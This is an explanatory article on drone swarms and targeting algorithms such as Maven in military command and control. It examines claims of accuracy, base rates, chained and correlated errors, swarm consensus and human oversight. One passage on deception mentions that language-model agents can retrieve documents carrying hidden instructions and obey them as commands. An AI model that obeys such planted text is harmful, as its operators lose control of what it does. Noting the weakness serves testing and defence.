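# Drone swarms and predictive algorithms in military command and control: claims of accuracy and the question of human oversight

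## What swarms and predictive algorithms do in military command

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and systems that a commander uses to learn what is happening, make decisions and direct forces. Since about 2017, armed forces have been automating parts of it by buying groups of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that coordinate their own movements, and by installing software that picks out possible targets in imagery, scores them, proposes plans and forecasts what units will need. Most of this software consists of decision support systems, which gather data and offer detections, rankings or plans to a person who formally decides. Makers and users claim that both technologies give a fuller picture of the battlefield, speed up decisions and are at least as accurate as people. It is disputed how much of this the evidence supports and how much judgement the person at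 the screen still exercises.

### From a sensor image to an order

Suppose a drone films a truck on a road. Before anyone fires at it, someone has to notice the truck, identify whose it is, determine its position, check that an attack on it would be lawful, and weigh it against other current targets. Staff then look for a unit with a suitable weapon in range. A commander approves the strike, the unit fires, and an analyst studies new imagery to see what the strike did. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes much the same sequence, based on the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, developed its targeting software.

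For a long time the sequence was slow because the video, satellite pictures, positions of friendly units and requests for approval sat in separate systems, and people carried results from one to the next. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there were eight or nine such systems in a March 2026 talk transcribed in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*.

Militaries now use software at most of these steps. Computer vision (models that recognise objects in images) marks the truck. A shared map shows where it is and which friendly forces are nearby. A ranking algorithm proposes a weapon, a digital workflow sends the request up the chain of command, and the same system stores the damage assessment afterwards.

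### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the American data-analysis company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence, targeting and command. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Outsiders cannot check the parts that rely on unpublished Palantir documents.

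In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Such sources include drone video, satellite images, radar and written intelligence reports. Vision models draw a yellow box around each object they classify as a possible target, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts are responsible for reviewing the labels. In Stanley's demonstration, three mouse clicks moved a detection into a targeting workflow, where each column represents a separate decision. The software then proposed which asset, such as an aircraft or a ground unit, should strike. A user can compare the candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack, and watch its effect through the same feeds.

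Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a newer addition. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe a tool for analysing files that a user uploads (Maven Threads), interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information (Maven Agent Studio), and a way to build automated functions without writing code (Maven Logic). Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may release to allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. An interpretation of intent is much harder to check than a single detection, which an analyst can check by looking inside the yellow box that marks it. The tools have run on Claude, a model from Anthropic, whose contract dispute with the Pentagon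 has led officials to look for other suppliers.

The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to search drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) reports that the first models went to special operations troops in Somalia, who found them useless and disconnected them. Later versions sometimes helped. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections in that period were wrong. Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and Palantir's prototype became the common display. The 18th Airborne Corps began trying it for targeting in 2020 and in 2022 was using it to pass possible Russian targets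 to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

Stanley acknowledges in his account of those years that the project had wrongly assumed it would be enough to give soldiers good detection models. At the corps's exercises, the detections arrived in a room where staff worked from whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. He says the large gains came from redesigning the workflow and connecting the systems, which took seven years. Some of the speed that officials credit to AI may therefore come from ordinary data integration, and the public figures do not separate the two.

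On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that his letter moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps, to Stanley's office. The contract ceiling had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. The order was meant to put Maven at the centre of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an older plan to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the services.

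Progress since then is hard to follow. In August an official told reporters that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), and other sources cautioned that the department had disclosed little about how far the system had moved beyond fragmented use. The growth in access is clearer. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence opened the platform to every Marine Corps command on 1 October. Before that, only specific commands had access, and only through a secret-level network.

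### Detection, scoring, planning and forecasting

Public debate tends to call all of these functions "AI". In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that this harms the debate, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. For example, a face-recognition service may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. A program that transcribes and summarises intercepted radio traffic does not process faces, but it may misread a harmless local expression as a threat.

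Detection means determining whether a visible object, such as a truck, is in an image and where it is. A person with the same image can usually check the result. Maven's yellow boxes are an example of detection.

Scoring systems assign a number to a person or place. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli database that combines phone and messaging records, social-media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each individual. They also describe Gospel, a related system that evaluates buildings and other structures. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. An individual's score is an inference about whether that person belongs to an armed group. Cameras don't record membership, so an analyst who wants to check the score needs other intelligence and time to read it.

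Plan generation produces a course of action, which is a proposal for which forces do what, when and by which route. Stanley used the term for choosing an asset to strike one target, a small matching problem with a few measurable criteria. The term also covers using a language model to draft a plan for a whole operation. That problem has no single correct answer, and two competent officers may disagree about the draft.

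Forecasting estimates future needs, such as when an engine part will fail or how much ammunition a brigade will use. For aircraft maintenance, the inputs are sensor readings, repair history, the weather the aircraft has flown through and the manufacturer's specifications. Mistakes ground aircraft or leave units short of supplies, but they seldom kill anyone directly.

### Swarms, massed drones and the human in the loop

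A swarm is a group of vehicles that share information and divide tasks among themselves, so the group does not depend on a single controller. Massed drones are many drones used at once, each flown by its own pilot, following its own pre-set route, or taking orders from one central point. The two can look alike from the ground, and a drone light show, in which hundreds of aircraft follow pre-programmed routes, looks more coordinated than either.

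The difference between massed drones and a swarm matters most when an enemy jams the radio. Massed drones that depend on a central point lose direction if the link fails. A swarm should carry on, though Wood and colleagues list how a drone behaves after losing contact with its swarm among the open problems, especially if it is armed. Steckler (2026) finds in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the vast majority of uncrewed vehicles in the war in Ukraine are far from autonomous, and that swarming there is immature and still under at least one pilot's control.

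Three terms describe the human role in such systems. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person watching it stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions have existed for decades.

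Maven has a human in the loop. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The phrase "human in the loop" describes a rule of procedure, not how much thought goes into each approval. One officer in Manson's book, whom Kraus quotes, described agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A weapon can also change category during an attack. On some Ukrainian drones, a pilot chooses the target and a guidance module completes the attack if jamming cuts the link, which takes the pilot out of the loop for the last stretch of flight.

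### What makers and users claim

The U.S. Army states in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that Maven improves situational awareness and speeds decisions. Palantir promises in its documents that every user will see the same live view of the battlefield. Probasco offers some support for the claim of wider awareness, reporting that without the software, the army staffs that coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to data from commercial and military satellites.

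Claims about speed come with the most figures. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS, drawing on Manson's book, cites an anonymous official of the same agency who described a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. The ratios match, so both accounts may well come from the same person. CSIS also credits the system with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran.

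The claim about staff comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell there of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had drawn on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If 20 people divided those recommendations among themselves and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. None of these figures measures how many targets were correct. Steckler accepts that the software has made American air strikes faster and more numerous, but points out that this has not produced strategic success in Iran, and compares the tally of targets to that of sorties over Vietnam.

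The public case for the accuracy of these systems is mostly argument. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the system's features, including human validation, and not on a count of errors. A Maven team member told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken a shot that he had seen kill friendly troops in 2011, and added, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Another team member blamed the slow adoption of AI for an American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Maven was not used in either case, so both men are describing what software would have done. Kraus considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear, because commanders with software that spots civilians sooner may also be tempted to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

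Officials present supply as the next field for these methods. War Room (2026), a podcast of the US Army War College, describes Maven's spread from intelligence analysis to targeting, logistics and disaster relief. According to Harper, Stanley said at a conference in September 2026 that the department was very good at tactical uses but not at understanding its data as a whole or connecting its supply chains back to procurement. He also asked whether those chains could sustain a war of months or years.

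### The evidence and the obstacle of secrecy

Evidence on these claims comes from several kinds of sources. Mathematics can show how errors combine in any system. A field trial shows that a machine worked on a day and at a site that its organisers chose. Controlled tests yield true error rates, because the testers know what is in each image, but the rates hold only for conditions like those of the test. Auditors can examine a programme's internal workings. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding its plan to link all the services and had yet to specify and track concrete goals. Reports from war describe real use, but they rely largely on officials and unnamed soldiers. Experiments on volunteers measure how people supervise machines when no lives are at stake, and researchers use simulated crises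 to explore decisions that nobody could test in a real one. Laws and directives set out what armed forces should do.

Independent measurements of systems in service are lacking. To work out how often a targeting system is right, a researcher would need the record of what it flagged and reliable knowledge of what was there. Armed forces hold the record, but often nobody knows what was there, because the strike destroyed the evidence or the enemy controls the area. Most of the remaining information is secret. Project Maven has for years been exempt from requests under the US freedom of information law, and its budget is classified. Probasco judged that details of the system should not be published while it is in operational use, and kept her interviewees anonymous. Wood and colleagues concede that discussing some military systems requires "educated guesswork".

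The number of Maven users is uncertain. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. Tom's Hardware gives a later figure of more than 20,000 active users and says the number had quadrupled since March 2024, which implies about 5,000 in that month. The discrepancy may arise because the first figure includes all accounts and the second only active users.

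The software also changes faster than anyone could publish a study of it. The corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles, and developers reworked one algorithm after soldiers noticed that shifting weather made it perform worse. A careful test from 2023 would describe a version that no longer exists. Without newer measurements, people keep citing the old ones. CSIS's most striking public measure of Maven's productivity is Probasco's comparison of the two targeting cells, which Tom's Hardware repeats. Probasco's study drew on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on a visit to one development exercise.

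## What an accuracy figure means and how errors combine

Secrecy keeps outsiders from measuring the error rates of targeting software in service, but a short calculation can show what any given set of error rates would lead to.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Take a detector that sorts objects into military vehicles and everything else. When it flags a real military vehicle, that is a true alarm, and when it flags anything else, that is a false alarm. A military vehicle that it passes over is a miss. Three ratios follow from these counts:

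- Recall = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + misses). This is the share of the real military vehicles that the system finds.
- False-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all objects that are not military vehicles.
- Precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms). This is the share of the flagged objects that really are military vehicles.

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, observes that developers tend to judge a system by its recall and false-positive rate, while its operators care about precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The same system can do well on the developers' measures and have low precision when what it is meant to detect is rare (has a low base rate).

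In an invented example, a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. The detector has a recall of 90 percent, so it finds 90 of the vehicles. Its false-positive rate is 2 percent, so it also flags 198 of the other 9,900 objects. Of its 288 alarms, 90 are true, a precision of 31 percent.

A salesman could call this detector "90 percent accurate", meaning its recall. If accuracy means the share of all objects sorted correctly, the figure is 98 percent. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99 percent on that measure, because 9,900 of the 10,000 objects are not military.

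Now change only the base rate. If half of the objects were military, the same detector would produce 4,500 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 98 percent. If only 10 of the 10,000 were military, it would produce 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, a precision of 4 percent. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

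*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026), a paper on credit ratings, rearranges the formula to give the minimum r ÷ f for a desired precision. At a base rate of 1 percent, a precision of 90 percent requires a ratio of 891. A detector with 90 percent recall would therefore need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the rate in the example.

A base rate of 1 percent is not unusually low. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, sampled squares 14 metres on a side from aerial photographs of Utah. Ordinary cars appeared in only 1,510 of the 270,557 squares in their test set, or about one in 180.

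When software searches for people, the base rate can be far lower. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces classified slides from 2012 about a US National Security Agency program. The program scored some 55 million phones in Pakistan on how closely their behaviour resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18 percent, which would mean 99,000 phones. More training data reduced the rate to 0.008 percent, or 4,400 phones. If 1,000 of the phones had belonged to real couriers, the improved version would have found 500 of them, and about nine out of ten alarms would still have been false. One of the top-scoring phones probably belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist. The slides show that phones were ranked, but not that anyone was attacked as a result. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent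 people?* casts doubt on the claim in its title.

Experts overlook base rates too. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) writes that specialists in detecting computer intrusions still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be, more than twenty years after a well-known paper warned them. According to *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022), one known remedy is to count in whole numbers instead of percentages, as in the example of the 10,000 objects.

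That example simplifies by assuming a fixed list of objects. A drone searching open country has no such list, and Cazares points out that nobody can count the places where nothing was present and no alarm sounded. The false-positive rate is therefore undefined. Testers instead report false alarms per hour or per square kilometre, which readers cannot compare with a percentage from a test on separate photographs.

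### What a human reviewer changes

In a system with a human in the loop, a person reviews the 288 alarms. If the reviewer keeps 95 percent of the true alarms and rejects 80 percent of the false ones, on average 85.5 true alarms and about 40 false ones remain, and precision rises to 68 percent. If the reviewer instead rejects only 30 percent of the false alarms, about 139 of them remain, and precision is 38 percent.

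| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 198 | 31% | 90% |
| Reviewer rejects 80% of false alarms | 85.5 | 39.6 | 68% | 85.5% |
| Reviewer rejects 30% of false alarms | 85.5 | 138.6 | 38% | 85.5% |

The phrase "a human approves every target" is true of both reviewers. How many false alarms a real reviewer rejects depends on the time available, access to other intelligence and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. At 72 seconds per alarm, the pace that Maven's published output would allow a 20-person cell, one person would need almost six hours to review all 288. No reviewer can recover the ten vehicles that the software missed, because the software never displays them.

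A second check helps most when it adds new information. Cazares describes an imaginary cargo scanner with a precision of 15 percent, whose alarms go to a more complex and expensive machine. The second machine raises precision to 81 percent and lowers recall from 90 to 88 percent. An analyst who has only the same blurred picture that misled the software may well make the same mistake.

Low precision also changes how people treat alarms. Cazares recalls a New York Times report that someone on an American warship off Bahrain in 1987 had switched off the radar-warning system's audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him. The operator was looking away when the system displayed a warning of an incoming Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

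### Errors along a chain

A strike on a truck depends on several steps, from detecting the truck to passing the order to a unit. If each of five such steps goes right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five go right in about 77 percent of cases (0.95⁵). For all five to go right 95 percent of the time, each step would have to go right about 99 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, though this matters less here than one might expect. The chain would succeed 95 percent of the time if the same difficult cases defeated every step, and 75 percent of the time if every failure fell on a different case. It matters more that the calculation leaves out correction. A lawyer who notices that the supposed truck is an ambulance corrects a mistake made three steps earlier, provided that the file still contains the picture.

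Software agents (programs that choose their own steps and tools in pursuit of a goal) make such chains longer and harder to inspect. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network with a promise of "rigorous testing". Its agents are to scan intelligence systems continuously and present options to commanders. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that the usual assumptions behind them hold poorly for such systems. Each output becomes the next input, so a small early variation can change all the steps that follow. Testers who treat the resulting errors as independent may think their estimates are more certain than they are.

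### Votes within a group of drones

A swarm can reduce errors by having several drones classify the same object and adopting the majority's answer. If eleven drones are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least six of them are right in 98.8 percent of cases. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting.

The result depends on the drones' errors being independent. Suppose all eleven drones run the same model and see much the same view of a wooden mock-up of a tank. If one errs, they all err, and the majority is right 80 percent of the time, as often as a single drone. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this limit formally. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that with correlated errors a majority can even be wrong more often than its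 average member, though never more than twice as often.

Real groups probably fall between full independence and full agreement. If one scene in ten misleads every drone, and each drone is independently right 89 percent of the time in the other nine, then each is right about 80 percent of the time overall. The majority can be right in at most 90 percent of cases, however many drones are added. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows in a more general model that shared errors set a minimum error rate for a majority vote.

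The size of the loss depends on the correlation between errors, written ρ, which runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the group's average, from which it follows that N voters carry about as much information as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different language models that were estimating rough quantities. Thirty answers from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent answers.

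Models that interpret images show the same pattern. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) asked 17 models from eight families questions about pictures and found that they were statistically equivalent to roughly three independent voters. On the largest test, a weighted vote beat the best single model by only 0.4 percentage points. Depending on the test, the best model was right but outvoted on 1.5 to 6.5 percent of questions.

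Buying models from several suppliers may reduce errors less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly.

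Voting does work in some settings. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the most common of several answers from one language model raised its score on school mathematics by 17.9 points, because its mistakes tended to occur in different places. None of these experiments used drones, whose views of a scene differ more than copies of the same question do. Still, the formula suggests that a swarm gains more from a few drones with different sensors, such as thermal and ordinary cameras, than from many copies of the same drone.

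### When conditions differ from the test

All of these calculations hold recall and the false-positive rate fixed, but both can change with the place, the season and the camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a camera starts to produce blurred pictures or a car designed for American roads is driven on British ones. In a label shift, the mix of categories changes while each category looks the same as before. A change in the base rate is a label shift, and it alters precision even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes. For example, a pickup truck that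 belonged to a farmer last year may now belong to an armed group and look the same in a photograph.

Fang and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, trained four car detectors on aerial photographs from New Zealand or from a mixed public collection, then tested them on photographs of Utah at the same scale. The detectors scored between 50 and 71 percent on a measure that averages precision across levels of recall. Adding artificial pictures in the style of Utah to the training data raised the best score to about 76 percent. To make those pictures, the researchers needed real photographs of Utah, each labeled by whether it contained a car. An army may have photographs of enemy territory, but reliable labels are harder to get.

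Testing models only on data from the same source as their training data can also hide differences between them. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three models to sort aerial photographs by type of scene. On new pictures from the same collection, the weakest model scored 98.2 percent and the strongest 98.8 percent. On pictures from another collection, the same two models scored 84.4 and 91.5 percent. A buyer who saw only the first pair of scores would have had little reason to prefer one model over the other.

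### What a confidence score leaves out

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each alarm. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that about 90 of every 100 alarms marked 0.9 are right. Calibration depends on the base rate too. Suppose alarms marked 0.9 were right 90 percent of the time in a test where half of the objects were military vehicles. If only 1 percent of the objects are military vehicles and everything else is unchanged, alarms with that score are right about 8 percent of the time.

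A low confidence score is also not a reliable sign that a picture is unfamiliar. Almansour and Tonguz tested whether their weakest model's confidence could separate familiar pictures from those in the other collection. Given one picture of each kind, it ranked them correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 pictures did better in many cases. These tests can show that conditions have changed, but they do not identify which pictures are bad, and the drone has to collect the batch first.

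An opponent makes matters worse by looking for conditions in which the detector fails. Errors are then no longer random, and a trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 303 photographs, collected for the study, of seven types of military vehicle under branches, nets or special multi-spectral covers. Most were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were usually easy to see. The difficulty was telling similar types apart. The set includes both the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, so a detector that confuses types can mistake one side for the other. Agents built on language models can be deceived in another way. Richard and colleagues describe how an agent can retrieve a document with a hidden instruction and treat that instruction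 as a command.

Old records cause errors that no detector score measures. Software may match a building to its database entry correctly and with high confidence, even if the entry predates a change in the building's use. Reporting on the strike at Minab in Iran concerns a database error of this sort. Richard and colleagues imagine a system at sea that keeps the picture of the area up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences together with sensor data without marking which is which, so the officer who takes over cannot tell how far to trust either.

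### What a usable accuracy claim has to state

Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two. They regard the argument as the weak link, because a test result supports a statement about the system in use only if the test resembled that use. A reader can judge the resemblance if the claim states the following:

- The task. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into one class, "vehicle", so that its authors could evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. A high score on that task would not show that a model can tell a tank from a bus.
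- The conditions, which include the place, season, weather, sensor, distance and any attempt at deception, as well as the date and the version of the software.
- The sample, with its size and base rate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a collection of mostly sharp, centred photographs of 18 types of military vehicle and another made from frames of three videos from Ukraine. Frames from one video resemble each other, so even thousands of them would cover few separate situations. A test may contain as many targets as other objects to save money, as Cazares suggests, if the testers then recalculate precision for a realistic base rate.
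- The reference truth, meaning how the testers knew the right answers. The analysts behind the courier program had seven known couriers and assumed that randomly chosen phones belonged to innocent people. One expert told SC Magazine that the training data were insufficient and the validation inadequate. Using another model to supply the answers is risky as well, because Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models that share its mistakes.
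- The human baseline. A claim that software matches people needs results from trained people who had the same pictures and a stated amount of time. The Maven team member who said that the machine could not be worse than a human offered no such comparison.
- The cost of each error. Missing an air-defence launcher may cost an aircraft and its crew, while a false alarm on a bus may kill its passengers. A lower alarm threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms, so the choice of threshold is partly a choice between these harms. In Li and Hai's data, setting the number of votes required for approval according to the costs of errors, and allowing for shared mistakes, reduced the expected loss by about 16 percent compared with a simple majority.

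The 60 percent figure that circulates for Maven can't be compared with the Air Force's 97 percent without knowing what each one measures and how it was tested. An invented claim with most of the necessary details might read: "On 8,000 winter drone images from two regions not used in training, in which 1 percent of vehicles were tanks, version 4 found 85 percent of the tanks, and 60 percent of its alarms were correct. Ground teams had confirmed every label. Analysts with one minute per image found 80 percent of the tanks, and 90 percent of their alarms were correct." In this example the software finds more tanks but the analysts raise fewer false alarms, so which is better depends on how much harm a missed tank or a false alarm would do.

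## Swarms and autonomous drones in field trials and in combat

Organisers of drone trials usually announce that the test went well and how many aircraft flew. The number of aircraft is a poor guide to how often the drones picked the wrong object or what the group did when its radio links failed, and organisers seldom announce those results.

### How a group coordinates

The simplest way to coordinate a swarm is for each drone to react to its neighbours. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each one three rules: keep a minimum distance from the nearest birds, match their speed and direction, and stay near the middle of the group. No bird has a plan or information about the whole flock. Such rules keep a group together but don't set its task. Drones can follow them if they know the positions and speeds of the aircraft around them, and when one drops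 out, the others close the gap.

Dividing up work takes more communication. Suppose two drones have to inspect two bridges. Drone A is 2 km from the north bridge and 3 km from the south bridge, while drone B is 3 km from the north bridge and 7 km from the south bridge. If the north bridge is assigned first, to the closest drone, A flies there and B has to fly to the south bridge, for a total of 9 km. If they swap bridges, the total is 6 km. A central computer can find the better plan by comparing the combinations. Drones without one can hold an auction, in which each sends the others its distance to each bridge as a bid and all of them apply the same rule to the bids. If some bids get lost, both drones may fly to the same bridge.

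To avoid this, the drones need to agree on the facts. Computers in large data centres also fail and lose contact with each other, and engineers commonly solve the problem by accepting a change to the shared record only when more than half of the group's members have confirmed it. Any two majorities have at least one member in common, so contradictory changes cannot both pass. A group of five drones can keep working after losing two, because the remaining three are still a majority.

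If jamming splits the five drones into groups of three and two, the three can still make decisions, but the two must either wait or act on an old record and risk doing a job that the others have also taken. Better software cannot remove this choice between acting and staying consistent while the link is down, a result computer scientists call the CAP theorem.

Radio capacity is another limit. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so in a large group each aircraft exchanges messages mainly with its neighbours, which relay them. Information from one edge of the group is slightly out of date when it reaches the other.

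Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two aircraft and one ground vehicle that guard a coast against drones. Their software combines radar, radio and camera reports only if they refer to moments within three seconds of each other. It then waits for a person's authorisation, sends the nearest aircraft to intercept and sends the ground vehicle to observe. In 60 runs with conflicting, outdated or unauthorised evidence, it never released a mission. The tests also exposed a flaw. A threat confirmed from camera evidence two seconds old still received a full ten seconds of validity, as if the evidence were new. The person's approval stays valid for 15 seconds, during which the software may release further missions against the same target.

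A swarm can handle a silent drone fairly easily, because the other drones detect the missing messages and reassign its job. A captured or faulty drone that sends false reports is harder to deal with. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that a group can guarantee agreement only if more than two-thirds of its members are reliable, unless the members use unforgeable signatures. Without such signatures, a swarm needs at least four drones to cope with one unreliable drone. Signatures prove who sent a report but can't show whether it is true.

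Borghoff and colleagues also gave each simulated vehicle a safety board that can veto dangerous commands. When a separate gate enforced the vetoes, the board prevented every collision that a forged mission or a compromised controller would have caused, but it prevented none when the design relied on the compromised controller to obey the vetoes. The whole experiment ran on one desktop computer, and the researchers say that some of the guarantees can only be confirmed on real hardware.

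### The dispute over what counts as a swarm

Drawing on three years of work and interviews with at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick (2025) argue in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could* that no true swarm exists yet. They define a swarm as a single distributed system whose members keep a shared picture synchronized and decide together what to do next, without a central controller, a lead drone or an internet connection. This definition excludes drone light shows, groups that follow a leader, and a hundred drones controlled by one operator.

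Bates and Quick illustrate the difference with an imaginary battle between two groups of 500 drones. The Blue drones fly in formation under one operator, and each attacks a nearby enemy. The Red drones assess the situation together and assign one drone to each target, so they waste less ammunition. When jamming cuts the links to headquarters, the Red drones still share the same picture of the battle over short-range radio, while the Blue drones lose the single point of control they depended on. Bates and Quick argue that better AI on each Blue drone would not fix this, because drones that disagree about the facts cannot act together, however intelligent each one is.

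Many of the people who would buy such systems see a lack of bandwidth as the obstacle, including all 25 US Army officers and civilian modernisation staff whom Bates and Quick interviewed. Bates and Quick argue that more bandwidth would only make units more dependent on distant data centres. They want the Pentagon to ask in its tenders for software that keeps a group's records consistent without a cloud connection.

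Bates is the founder and chief executive of Cachai, a start-up that licenses this kind of software, and Quick runs a consulting firm in the same field. Their technical point is still correct, because a group that depends on one controller fails when the controller does. But their commercial interest is a reason for caution about their definition, which makes their type of product a requirement. They compare a swarm to an ant colony, but ants coordinate through scent trails and contact, not by synchronising a common map. Drones that coordinated as ants do might keep working under jamming and still not meet their definition. The claim that no swarm exists is also hard to establish by interview, especially for secret programmes and for China, where Bates and Quick say research on such systems is emerging.

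Robert Tollast defends a looser use of the word "swarm" in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, the London defence institute. He describes current technology as "single operator, multi-platform", meaning that one person directs several vehicles through software. His main argument is that one operator with a planning app can already direct tens of fixed-wing drones, each able to change its route or turn back when it meets jamming, and that an army that waits for full collective intelligence would go without these gains. Tollast also cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, planned without such software, are less efficient than smaller salvos.

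The two sides agree on most of the facts. Tollast, too, finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. According to Steckler, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026. That month, the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) defined swarming as uncrewed systems coordinating autonomously to accomplish a mission, a definition that does not require a synchronised picture. The service still judged that deploying even such swarms would probably require further advances in AI, networking or both.

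What a group of drones is called matters less to a commander than what it can still do after losing contact with its operator. Testers could check this by cutting the link, removing a few drones and recording whether the rest share out the unfinished tasks. The organisers of the main 2026 trials have not published such a result.

### Field trials from Perdix to CURTAIN CALL

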